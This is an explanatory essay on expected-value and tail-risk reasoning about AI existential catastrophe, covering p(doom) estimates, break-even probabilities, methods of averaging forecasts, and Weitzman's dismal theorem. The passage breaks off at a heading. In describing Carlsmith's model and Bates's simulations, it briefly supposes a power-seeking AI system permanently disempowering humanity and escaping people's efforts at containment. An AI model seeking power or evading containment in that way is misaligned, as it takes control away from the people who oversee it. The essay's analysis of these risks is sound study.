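# Tail-risk arguments about AI catastrophe and their sensitivity to small changes in probability

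## The argument from small probabilities and enormous losses

Arguments for precaution against artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with the size of a possible loss: AI systems, or people using them, might kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Proponents argue that although this may be unlikely, the loss would be so large that reducing its probability further is worth large sacrifices. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gave this reasoning its best-known form, and people now apply it to AI treaties, safety budgets and bans. Critics answer that nobody knows the probability, and that the conclusion depends on the number one chooses.

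### Expected value and the other terms

The arithmetic is the same as for fire insurance. *Expected value* is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take a house worth $400,000 with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. The expected loss is $400. No owner ever loses exactly $400 this way; almost all lose nothing and an unlucky few lose the house. Still, an insurer with many such houses on its books will pay out about $400 per house per year, so a policy at $300 is a bargain. If the true chance is 1 in 4,000, the expected loss falls to $100 and the same policy is a poor deal, at least in money. (People sensibly pay somewhat over the odds for insurance, because losing a home hurts more than the dollar sum suggests.)

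New wiring, unlike insurance, lowers the chance of a fire. It is therefore a *precaution*, a measure that requires giving something up now and makes a later catastrophe less probable. Suppose the wiring lowers the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The *baseline risk* is the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the measure, here 1 in 1,000. The *risk reduction* is the amount by which the measure lowers that probability, here also 1 in 2,000. The wiring is worth $200 a year because it halves the $400 expected loss.

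A *tail risk* is an outcome far from the typical one, with low probability and very large loss, such as a house fire for a family. For humanity, the extreme case is an *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of that definition is broad. Bostrom includes futures in which people survive but never reach technological maturity, and others in which they reach it in a form that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) says it is not completely clear what the notion amounts to, and surveys rival definitions, some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. The probability of existential catastrophe is at least as high as the probability of extinction and may be much higher, so it matters which of the two a speaker means.

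*p(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People commonly give it without a date or an exact definition, so it is often unclear what they mean. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The number is a credence, or degree of belief, and is not based on a record of past cases. Bostrom explains the idea with a cave that may contain a hungry lion. To someone outside who cannot tell whether the lion is there, the cave is unsafe, even if it happens to be empty.

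### The argument, and eight million expected lives

In these terms the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An existential catastrophe caused by AI would be an enormous loss.
2. The baseline risk of such a catastrophe is not negligible.
3. Some available measure would lower that risk.
4. Therefore the measure is worth taking, even at a large cost.

The step to line 4 assumes that expected value is the right guide to choices of this kind, which some philosophers deny. It also needs more than line 3 provides, because whether a slight reduction in probability is worth a large expense depends on the size of the reduction.

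In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) argues that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1%, doing so is surely worthwhile, since the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. That figure is 0.001 times a world population of about 8.2 billion. Counting only people now alive reflects a *person-affecting view*. The 0.1% is a supposition, and Gowers says he does not really know how worried to be. He wrote after joining the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded. Tsimerman had announced, right after receiving a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers reports Tsimerman's opinion that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than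 mathematicians can.

The cut could as easily be 0.001% or 0.00001%, two or four *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) smaller. The number of lives saved falls by the same factors. For comparison, the last column below gives the cost of saving as many people with malaria bed nets, at $5,000 a life. That figure is a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) presents it as the alternative for an altruist with money to spend.

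| Cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | Expected lives saved | Cost of saving as many with bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 million | $41 billion |
| 0.001 | 82,000 | $410 million |
| 0.00001 | 820 | $4.1 million |

No bed-net programme could spend $41 billion at a constant price per life saved, so the top figure is notional. The lower two are more useful. If an institute like Tsimerman's costs $20 million and cuts the risk by 0.001%, it saves about twenty times as many lives in expectation as the same money spent on nets. If it cuts the risk by only 0.00001%, the nets save five times as many. Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value existing lives at around $10 million each. Regulators use this figure, the *value of a statistical life*, to price small reductions in the risk of death. At that rate, even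 the 820 lives saved by the smallest cut are worth $8.2 billion, so a government can easily justify paying for a cut that would be a poor use of a charity's money.

The percentages are also ambiguous. Thorstad distinguishes absolute risk reduction, which subtracts percentage points from a risk, from relative risk reduction, which removes a fraction of it. Saving eight million lives in expectation requires an absolute reduction of a tenth of a percentage point, whatever the initial risk. If mathematicians instead removed a thousandth of a 10% risk, the risk would fall by 0.01 of a percentage point and the expected saving would be 820,000 lives. With an initial risk of 1%, it would be 82,000.

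Bostrom's own version takes an *impersonal view*, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, 10<sup>16</sup> more people could live lives of ordinary length. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. In an earlier passage, reproduced on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page, he argues that reducing the risk by a single percentage point would be worth delaying space settlement by over 10 million years. At this scale, uncertainty about the odds hardly seems to matter, because even a reduction ten thousand times smaller than the millionth of a percentage point would still save ten thousand.

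Thorstad objects that a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is larger than it sounds. The 10<sup>16</sup> lives will exist only if humanity survives ten million consecutive centuries. If every century carries the same risk *r*, the chance of that is (1 − *r*)<sup>10,000,000</sup>, and for it to reach even 10<sup>−8</sup>, *r* can be no more than about two in a million. Many writers put existential risk from all causes at fifteen to twenty percent for this century alone. The reduction could therefore require the risk to fall about a hundred thousandfold and stay there, which people alive today could hardly bring about. The objection does not apply to the eight-million figure, which counts people who are already alive.

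### What precaution costs

The large cost in line 4 can be something other than money. Jones points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States effectively spent about 4% of its GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Limiting AI development could also slow growth, and some of the lost benefits would be medical. In *against doom and pause ai*, the pseudonymous segyges quotes Bostrom's reply to the slogan that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone dies. Bostrom says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now living is on course to die anyway. If advanced AI would bring cures sooner, a delay would mean that some people die of diseases it could have cured.

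A ban also restricts liberty, because enforcing it requires inspectors, licences and limits on what people may research or compute. Taken far enough, these controls could lead to a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. Bostrom gives such a regime as an example of permanent stagnation, which he classes as an existential catastrophe. Rivalry between developers is a more immediate worry. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the AI companies' dilemma as a choice between slowing down and perhaps falling behind, or pressing ahead and perhaps losing control. If a careful developer stops and a careless one does not, the pause may raise the risk it was meant to lower. In that case, the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the case against the pause.

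### How the 10% figure became public

For years p(doom) was mostly insiders' slang. It dates back at least to a 2009 comment on the web forum LessWrong and spread more widely in 2023. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before about 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), backed him, writing "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" in a post that VandeHei and Allen printed in full. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). GDN Online reported that he also called the risk from existing models "low" and did not explain how extinction would happen.

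Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the warning, and that a Pentagon official dismissed it as a doom loop. Little of the content was new, but Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that people were now scared enough to believe it. Part of the shock may have come from how people outside the labs understand such probabilities. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that inside a lab a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas outside it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

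Some critics accused the companies of hyping their products before selling shares to the public, though Coxon had left two months before his own equity would have vested. Others criticized the estimate itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", but restates Hubinger's forecast as a chance of destruction "by 2030", when he had said within a decade. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, points out that Hubinger had earlier put his chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. The difference need not mean that he changed his mind, because existential risk is broader than extinction and his ten-year forecast excludes anything that happens later.

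### How likely, and how much an act would change it

Nearly all of this dispute concerned how likely catastrophe is. A decision also depends on how much a given act would change that likelihood, and public debate tends to conflate the two. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% but thinks nothing can change it has no reason to fund prevention. If another person puts it at 2% and believes a treaty would halve the risk, they should expect the treaty to reduce it by one percentage point, which equals 82 million lives saved in expectation.

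People who accept the same p(doom) can still support opposite policies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Wright observes that company leaders cite the odds of an AI apocalypse as a reason to keep building, arguing that they can help humanity avoid the worst outcome and that adversaries would press ahead anyway. Both sides could accept a probability of 10% and disagree about what stopping would do. The baseline probability does limit how much risk any measure can remove. If the chance of extinction is only 0.05%, nobody can cut it by 0.1 of a percentage point. Within that limit, p(doom) alone does not indicate what a treaty or a research institute would achieve.

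### What "fragile" means

A conclusion is *fragile* if changing the probability within the range the evidence allows would reverse the recommended action. The relevant probability may be the baseline risk or the risk reduction, depending on which one determines the decision. The case for funding the $20 million institute looks fragile when the alternative is bed nets. The recommendation reverses if the cut in risk is below about 0.00005 of a percentage point, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish a cut of 0.001% from one of 0.00001%. If each life saved is instead valued at $10 million, the institute is worth funding across that whole range, even though the uncertainty is the same.

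Uncertainty by itself does not make a conclusion fragile. Critics of p(doom) have mostly argued that the probability is uncertain, and they have a good case. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's solution to vague forecasting was to tie each prediction to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

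A wild guess at the probability does little harm, however, when every plausible value leads to the same decision. If a measure is worth taking whether the baseline risk is 1% or 20%, nobody needs to settle which figure is right. It is an open question whether real AI proposals are like this, and the answer may well differ between a modest research budget and a decades-long ban. Anyone who claims that the case for a proposal is fragile has to show it for that proposal, and the case for inaction can be fragile too. A donor who turns the institute down because bed nets save more lives is also relying on a very small number, the assumption that the institute's work would lower the risk by less than 0.00005 of a percentage point.

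## How an expected value responds when the probability changes

The threshold for the $20 million institute came from a simple division, and the same division works for any precaution. Let C be the cost of a measure, L the loss in a catastrophe, p the baseline risk, and f the fraction of that risk the measure would remove. The risk reduction is f × p, so the expected benefit is f × p × L. The measure is worth taking if this comes to more than C. The two are equal when the baseline risk is

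p* = C / (f × L),

which is the *break-even probability*. To decide, one does not need to know p, only whether it is above or below p*. American security analysts use the method against terrorism, where probabilities are also hard to come by, and it has an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon, DHS (2010). In 2007 the research institute RAND turned to it for a border-security rule because the available data could not support an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. In October 2025 RAND researchers applied similar reasoning to AI, exploring what must be true for different safeguards to justify their costs.

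### A $100 billion measure

A hypothetical programme of safety research and inspections costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. The loss from such a catastrophe is $3.4 quadrillion if we count only the 340 million people now living in the United States and value each life at the regulators' figure of $10 million. The break-even probability is $100 billion divided by a tenth of that loss, or about 0.03% (1 in 3,400).

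Nobody could ever pay $3.4 quadrillion, which is over a hundred times what the country produces in a year. The figure comes from adding up what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, so it is easier to judge per person. The programme costs each American about $294. At $10 million a life, that is a fair price for lowering one's chance of death by 3 in 100,000, which is a tenth of a 0.03% risk.

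The calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for preventing catastrophes can rest on standard cost-benefit analysis, without appeal to the far future. Including more people would lower the threshold. With all 8.2 billion people at the same $10 million each, p* falls to about 0.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from this relation: the bigger the possible bang, the lower the bar for taking it seriously. (An infinite loss would push the bar to zero, which causes troubles of its own.)

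The fraction f matters as much as the loss, though it gets less attention. If the programme removes a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, p* rises to 0.3%, and if it removes a thousandth, p* rises to 3%. If f is below about 0.003%, the programme could not pay for itself even if catastrophe were certain.

### When one percentage point matters

Estimates of p vary widely. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, quotes surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of extinction caused by AI before 2100. The median was 3% among domain experts and 0.38% among *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions. College graduates gave a median of 2% in the standard survey. Their median fell to 1 in 30 million in a follow-up that first showed them examples of rare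 events, such as death by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". Here is what the $100 billion programme would be worth at some of these figures.

| Baseline risk | Expected benefit | Benefit as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $10 trillion | 102 |
| 0.38% | $1.3 trillion | 13 |
| 0.03% (break-even) | $100 billion | 1 |
| 1 in a million | $340 million | 0.003 |
| 1 in 30 million | $11 million | 0.0001 |

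Each extra percentage point of baseline risk adds $3.4 trillion to the benefit, whatever the starting probability. At a baseline risk of 50%, an error of one point doesn't affect whether a $100 billion programme is worth funding, because the benefit is $170 trillion at 50% and about $173 trillion at 51%. Near zero, the same error can reverse the decision, because the programme returns 34 times its cost if the risk is 1% and nothing if the risk is zero.

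How wrong a probability estimate can be without changing the conclusion depends on its ratio to p*. The superforecasters' 0.38% could be ten times too high and the programme would still be worth buying. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million could be underestimating it by a factor of 200 and would still be right to refuse. But someone whose estimate is 0.04% would have to change sides if it turned out to be a third too high. Charles Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% risk justifies "economically large and meaningful" action, and 1% is well above p*.

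When a measure costs more, the decision is sensitive to changes in a higher range of probabilities. If removing the same tenth of the risk costs $5 trillion, p* is about 1.5%. The experts' 3% then supports the measure and the superforecasters' 0.38% counts against it, although both estimates support the $100 billion version. A small probability therefore does not by itself make the conclusion fragile. If the estimate is 2%, a small change could reverse the decision on the $5 trillion measure but not on the $100 billion one.

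### Is this peculiar to AI?

A sceptic might reply that every expected value is linear in the probability, not just those in arguments about AI catastrophe. Doubling the chance of a fire doubles the expected loss, but nobody concludes that the argument for fire insurance is fragile.

That is mathematically correct, but insurers have better evidence. They have counted fires for centuries and can estimate the chance of fire for a given type of house fairly precisely, so they know which side of the threshold a policy is on. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and the estimates in the table fall on both sides of p*. In another survey that titotal reproduces, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. If the programme removed a tenth of that five-year risk, its benefit would be between $3,400 and $34 trillion.

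More data on ordinary events might not help much in estimating the probability of a catastrophe. titotal fits a trend to the death tolls of over 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to the death of the whole human race. This gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years, a figure titotal warns against taking very seriously. The records cover about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line bent downwards very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower.

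Ignorance is no reason to settle on a middling figure either. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and feels it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption within 50 years. He says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Ed's modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700, and a person who says "I don't know much about AI, so let's call it 5%" may be doing the same thing. (Unlike Ed, that person has no geologist to correct them.)

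Still, a government that does nothing has also made a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement, because they have no alternative. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, accepted that expected value is harder to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities, but thought that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would mean giving up a disciplined way to reckon with the loss. Both points seem fair, but they leave open what to do when several rough estimates fall on different sides of p*. The usual answer is to average them.

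### Two ways to average

Suppose you give equal credence to two estimates of the chance of extinction from AI, 5% and one in a million. Their arithmetic mean is 2.5%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 0.02%.

This choice determines whether the expected benefit of the $100 billion programme exceeds its cost. The expected benefit is $8.5 trillion at a probability of 2.5%, but only about $76 billion at the geometric mean.

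The arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the low view changes from one in a million to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean stays at 2.5%, while the geometric mean drops to 0.0007%. If the high view changes from 5% to 10%, the arithmetic mean doubles. The high estimate's influence is justified, because if there is a 50% chance that the 5% view is correct, that view alone contributes a 2.5% chance of extinction, however low the other estimate is. A reader who finds the mean too high can dispute the weights, but bringing it below p* would require giving the 5% view less than about a 0.6% chance of being right.

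*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on LessWrong, defends the arithmetic mean on more general grounds. It argues against the geometric mean of *odds*, the form forecasters prefer, in which a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9. At small probabilities, odds and probabilities are nearly equal. Suppose there are three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen, and each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. By symmetry, the pooled probability of each event should be a third. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each, which adds up to 97.5% instead of 100%.

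The replies to the post are mostly about track records. Several commenters say that on single yes-or-no questions, such as those on the forecasting site Metaculus, averaging the logarithms of the odds (which amounts to taking their geometric mean) has beaten averaging the probabilities. One commenter gives a counterexample to averaging the probabilities, in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make buying a large number of tickets seem worthwhile.

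Another commenter answers with a case that has the same numbers. Ten people estimate the probability that you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine look only at the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up in a database, found that every known variant of the Covid-19 virus contains it, and says 1 in 10. In this case, only the tenth estimate deserves any weight. The figures alone don't distinguish this case from the lottery, so no rule of averaging can replace a judgement about why the high estimate is high.

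Once the weights are settled, the arithmetic mean is better for a decision about AI, because the benefit of a precaution is proportional to the probability. In past forecasting, the geometric mean has often been a good way to combine forecasts from many people who have seen overlapping evidence, so someone could reasonably use it to summarise a panel. But it would be a mistake to use it to average the probabilities one is undecided between and then multiply the result by the loss.

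### The dispute over *'Dissolving' AI Risk*

The best-known attempt to lower p(doom) by handling uncertainty differently had this problem. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* estimated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, though most of the people whose opinions went into the calculation gave far higher figures. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges said they did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

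Bates started from a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful AI systems, aligning such systems must be hard, and a system seeking power must succeed in permanently disempowering humanity. Forty-two readers of online forums interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step. Multiplying the typical answers gives about a 19% probability of catastrophe.

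Bates then had a computer pick a random respondent's answer separately for each of the six steps, multiply the six answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, because low answers affect a product more than high ones. A single answer of 1% keeps the product at 1% or less, since no step can multiply it by more than 100%. A few of the simulated worlds were very dangerous, while many were fairly safe. The geometric mean of the odds across all of them was 1.6%.

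Readers objected that the arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%, six times higher than the essay's 1.6%. One of them showed that 1.6% cannot be the overall probability, because the risk was above 35% in 7.6% of the simulated worlds, and those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%. Bates replied that the geometric mean was only a weak preference and that the essay was about the spread of the results, which any single average conceals. Another commenter proposed using the geometric mean when pooling estimates from people who have each weighed all the evidence, and the arithmetic mean when the inputs are rival models of which only one can be right.

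Another complaint was about shuffling answers between people. Suppose one respondent gives 10% at each of the six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with an arithmetic mean of 47%. If a computer shuffles their answers step by step, the mean of the products falls to 2.6%, because most of the chains now contain several of the first person's 10% answers. Shuffling makes sense if people's views on the six steps are unrelated, but often they are related, since someone who is pessimistic about alignment may well be pessimistic about containment too. titotal gives a cautionary example from politics. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won it, and the most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, when a candidate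 who clears one is more likely to clear the next.

Bates tested the point by multiplying each respondent's own six answers, and the comparison shows how much the headline depends on method.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shuffled between people | 1.6% | 9.7% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

All four numbers come from the same survey. The lowest is more than fifty times the break-even probability of the $100 billion programme, so the dispute doesn't affect that decision. (Bates's respondents were estimating permanent disempowerment, which is broader than extinction, so the loss in lives might be smaller.) If the programme cost $10 trillion, p* would be about 3%, which is above both figures in the left-hand column and below both in the right-hand column, so the decision would depend on which column was used.

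### The chance that the argument is wrong

Some people think the risk is far lower than anything in Bates's survey, and have an argument to prove it. They face a difficulty that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out for risk assessments in physics. When a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write r for the report's figure, e for the chance that its argument is flawed, and s for the chance of the disaster if it is. The overall probability is then

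(1 − e) × r + e × s.

This is a weighted arithmetic mean, and again the larger estimate tends to dominate. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

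The second term also sets a floor, because the overall probability cannot be less than e × s, whatever the report's own number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the example of the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke in Oxford about the possibility that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that destroys the Earth and mentioned probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number that small. If there is one chance in a million that this argument contains a mistake, the last thirty or so zeros carry no information about the real risk.

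Even careful arguments are sometimes flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, ran for five years on a safety case with a gap in it. The physicists had reasoned that the collisions were safe because cosmic rays cause similar ones all the time and the Earth is still here. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to observe its destruction, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. They repaired the argument and the risk still came out very low, but the gap is a reason to be more cautious about trusting safety reports.

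The correction makes little difference to estimates that are already moderate, as most published figures for AI risk are. Ord and colleagues remark that it might turn 10% into 10.001%. It matters for someone who puts the risk at one in 30 million or calls it impossible. Suppose this person allows a 10% chance that their reasoning about AI is mistaken, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is. Their probability of extinction must then be at least 0.1%, which is three times p* for the $100 billion programme, so the expected-value argument commits them to buying it.

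The 1% is the weak part. If it were 0.1%, the floor would drop to 0.01% and the programme would no longer be worthwhile. Ord and colleagues concede that for the collider "we really have very little idea" what value to put on s. Many bad arguments have true conclusions, so an error in a proof that the Earth is safe does not mean the Earth is in much danger. The formula therefore rules out absurdly small probabilities but does not establish that the true probability is above any particular threshold.

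A sceptic can also justify a lower probability by finding further arguments that do not depend on the first. Mangano and Steven Giddings did this for black holes. Theory predicts that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If that is wrong, they should still be unable to shed their electric charge, and the effects of charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have shown whether they are dangerous. If that is wrong too, the black holes would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to swallow it or would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the black holes to threaten the Earth. Anyone who thinks extinction by AI is practically impossible needs similarly independent arguments, not several versions of the same intuition.

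Ord and colleagues also apply the reasoning to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that one should take safety reports at face value. A report's estimate of one in a billion still rises to about one in ten million, because the remaining 10% of the weight goes to an estimate of one in a million. The same reasoning implies that someone with an argument for near-certain doom should lower their estimate somewhat, since the probability is very likely lower if the argument is flawed.

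### Measures that might raise the risk

Ord and colleagues argue that people can still reasonably act even if no argument can prove an act perfectly safe. Their example is dropping a pencil. Where there is no plausible mechanism for catastrophe, they say, the world is just as likely to end because someone did not drop the pencil, so the two tiny expected losses cancel.

The same answer creates a problem for precautions, which may also either raise or lower the risk. The formula for p* assumes that f is positive. Suppose instead that a $100 billion measure has a probability q of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 of a percentage point, and otherwise raises it by the same amount. On the earlier values, 0.1 of a point is worth $3.4 trillion. If q is 52%, the measure has an expected benefit of $136 billion, which exceeds its cost. If q is 48%, it does $136 billion of expected harm in addition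 to costing $100 billion. The break-even value of q is about 51.5%.

The calculation does not depend on the baseline risk, so agreement about p(doom) would not settle the matter. A larger loss makes the case for a measure easier when the direction of its effect is certain. Here, doubling the loss lowers the break-even value of q only from 51.5% to 50.7%, and anyone who puts q at 48% should expect twice the harm. Appealing to the size of the stakes therefore fails against an opponent who thinks a measure is slightly more likely to backfire than to help, as some critics of a pause in AI development do. If the possible harm is larger than the possible gain, the break-even value of q is higher. If the harm is twice the gain, q has to exceed two thirds.

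People disagree about whether asteroid deflection technology would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, because it could also be used to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. titotal quotes a forum post which assumes that steering one towards the Earth is ten times harder than deflecting one, and calculates that the technology makes us safer only if the chance of malicious use this century is below 1 in 10,000. The post argues that putting the chance that low would be overconfident. titotal disagrees, arguing that hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, that a deflection mission needs the cooperation of dozens or hundreds of people, and that it is much easier to miss a planet than to hit one.

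titotal has the better of this exchange. The rarity of murderous people would not be enough by itself (one person in 10,000 is still over 800,000 people worldwide), but almost none of them will ever run a space programme. Mechanisms like these can move q a long way from 50%. For AI the mechanisms are more contested, because they involve how rival companies and governments would react, and a policy whose q lies somewhere between 40% and 60% has no reliable sign at all.

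### When it pays to find out more

Learning more before deciding can be very valuable when the probability is near the threshold. The *value of information* is the amount by which the expected result improves if one can find something out before choosing. It is zero when every answer would lead to the same choice. For example, a government that considers 0.38% and 3% equally likely to be the true risk would not improve its decision on the $100 billion programme by finding out which is right, because it should buy the programme in either case.

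For the $5 trillion measure, the government's average estimate of the risk is 1.69%, a little above the break-even 1.5%. If it has to choose now, it should go ahead, and its expected net gain is about $0.75 trillion. If it could learn the true risk first, it would act only if the risk were 3%. The benefit would then be $10.2 trillion and the net gain $5.2 trillion. Since there is a 50% chance of this, the expected net gain is $2.6 trillion. Learning the true risk before deciding is therefore worth up to about $1.85 trillion, more than twice the expected net gain from acting now.

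Bates concludes that if some possible worlds are fairly safe and others very dangerous, funders should spend much more on finding out which kind we live in and less on refining the average. The most informative step in Bates's simulations was containment, meaning whether people could stop an AI system that had begun to acquire power. If they probably could, most of the dangerous worlds can be ruled out. The $1.85 trillion is an upper limit because it assumes research that settles the question completely, while real research would only shift the odds. Evidence about f or q can be as valuable as evidence about p, and may be easier to get, because researchers can test an inspection method without waiting for a catastrophe.

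Waiting for a clear answer also has a cost. If the 3% risk is spread evenly over the years to 2100, delaying the $5 trillion measure by a year loses about $140 billion of benefit in the dangerous case, which is small compared with the $1.85 trillion that a clear answer is worth. If the whole 3% falls within the next three years, a year's delay loses $3.4 trillion in that case, or $1.7 trillion after allowing for the even chance that the risk is really 0.38%. That is nearly as much as the answer is worth, and a study that took eighteen months would not be worth waiting for.

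## When the tail decides everything: fat tails, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

So far the loss has been fixed and only its probability has varied, but most dangers also vary in size. An epidemic can kill a hundred people or a hundred million, so the expected loss has to account for every possible death toll. For many risks, the rare extremes add little to it. A distribution has a *fat tail* if the probability of larger outcomes falls so slowly that the extremes can dominate the average. The expected loss may then depend mostly on events that nobody has ever observed. Economists worked out much of the theory in an argument about climate change between Martin Weitzman of Harvard and William Nordhaus of Yale.

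### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asked how much people today should give up to guarantee people two centuries from now one more unit of consumption. That depends on how poor those people will be, since an extra unit is worth more to people who have less. Economists often value an extra unit at C<sup>−η</sup>, where C is consumption as a multiple of today's and η (eta) is the degree of risk aversion. If η is 2, which Weitzman takes as plausible, an extra unit is worth four times as much as today if a catastrophe halves consumption, and 10,000 times as much if consumption falls to a hundredth of today's level.

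The usual model assumes that the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. Apart from a discount for the delay, the expected value of the extra unit is then exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. An extra unit is extremely valuable after a deep collapse in consumption, but as collapses get deeper, their probability falls faster than the value of the extra unit rises.

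The formula assumes that s is known, but people estimate it from limited observations and may underestimate it. Averaging over bell curves of different widths to account for this gives Student's t-distribution, which looks almost like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails. With eleven observations, the chance of a result five units of spread below the average is about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million on a bell curve of known width. More observations thin the tail, though no finite number makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

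This difference makes the expected value infinite. As growth falls further below the average, its probability on the t-distribution shrinks like a power of the shortfall, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power. With η at 2, eleven observations and a modest spread, this happens when consumption falls to roughly 0.4% of today's level. Beyond that point, each further stretch of the tail adds more to the sum than the one before, so the sum has no limit. Weitzman called this result the *dismal theorem*. If η is above 1, the expected loss of wellbeing is also infinite.

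Weitzman argued that, other things equal, an extreme event should matter more when its probability is vaguer, because uncertainty about the spread of outcomes fattens the tail. This is the opposite of the common practice of dismissing tiny probabilities of disaster as too speculative. He did not think anybody should pay an infinite price to avoid disaster, so he set a floor under consumption to get a finite answer. He tied the floor to something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilization as a whole. If society values its survival at a hundred times consumption per head, the floor is about 1% of today's level, which in the example above cuts off the tail before the runaway part begins. At a thousand times, the floor is 0.1%, and some of the runaway part remains. Weitzman admitted that nobody knows the right multiple, though he presumed it was much higher than a hundred.

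### Nordhaus's reply

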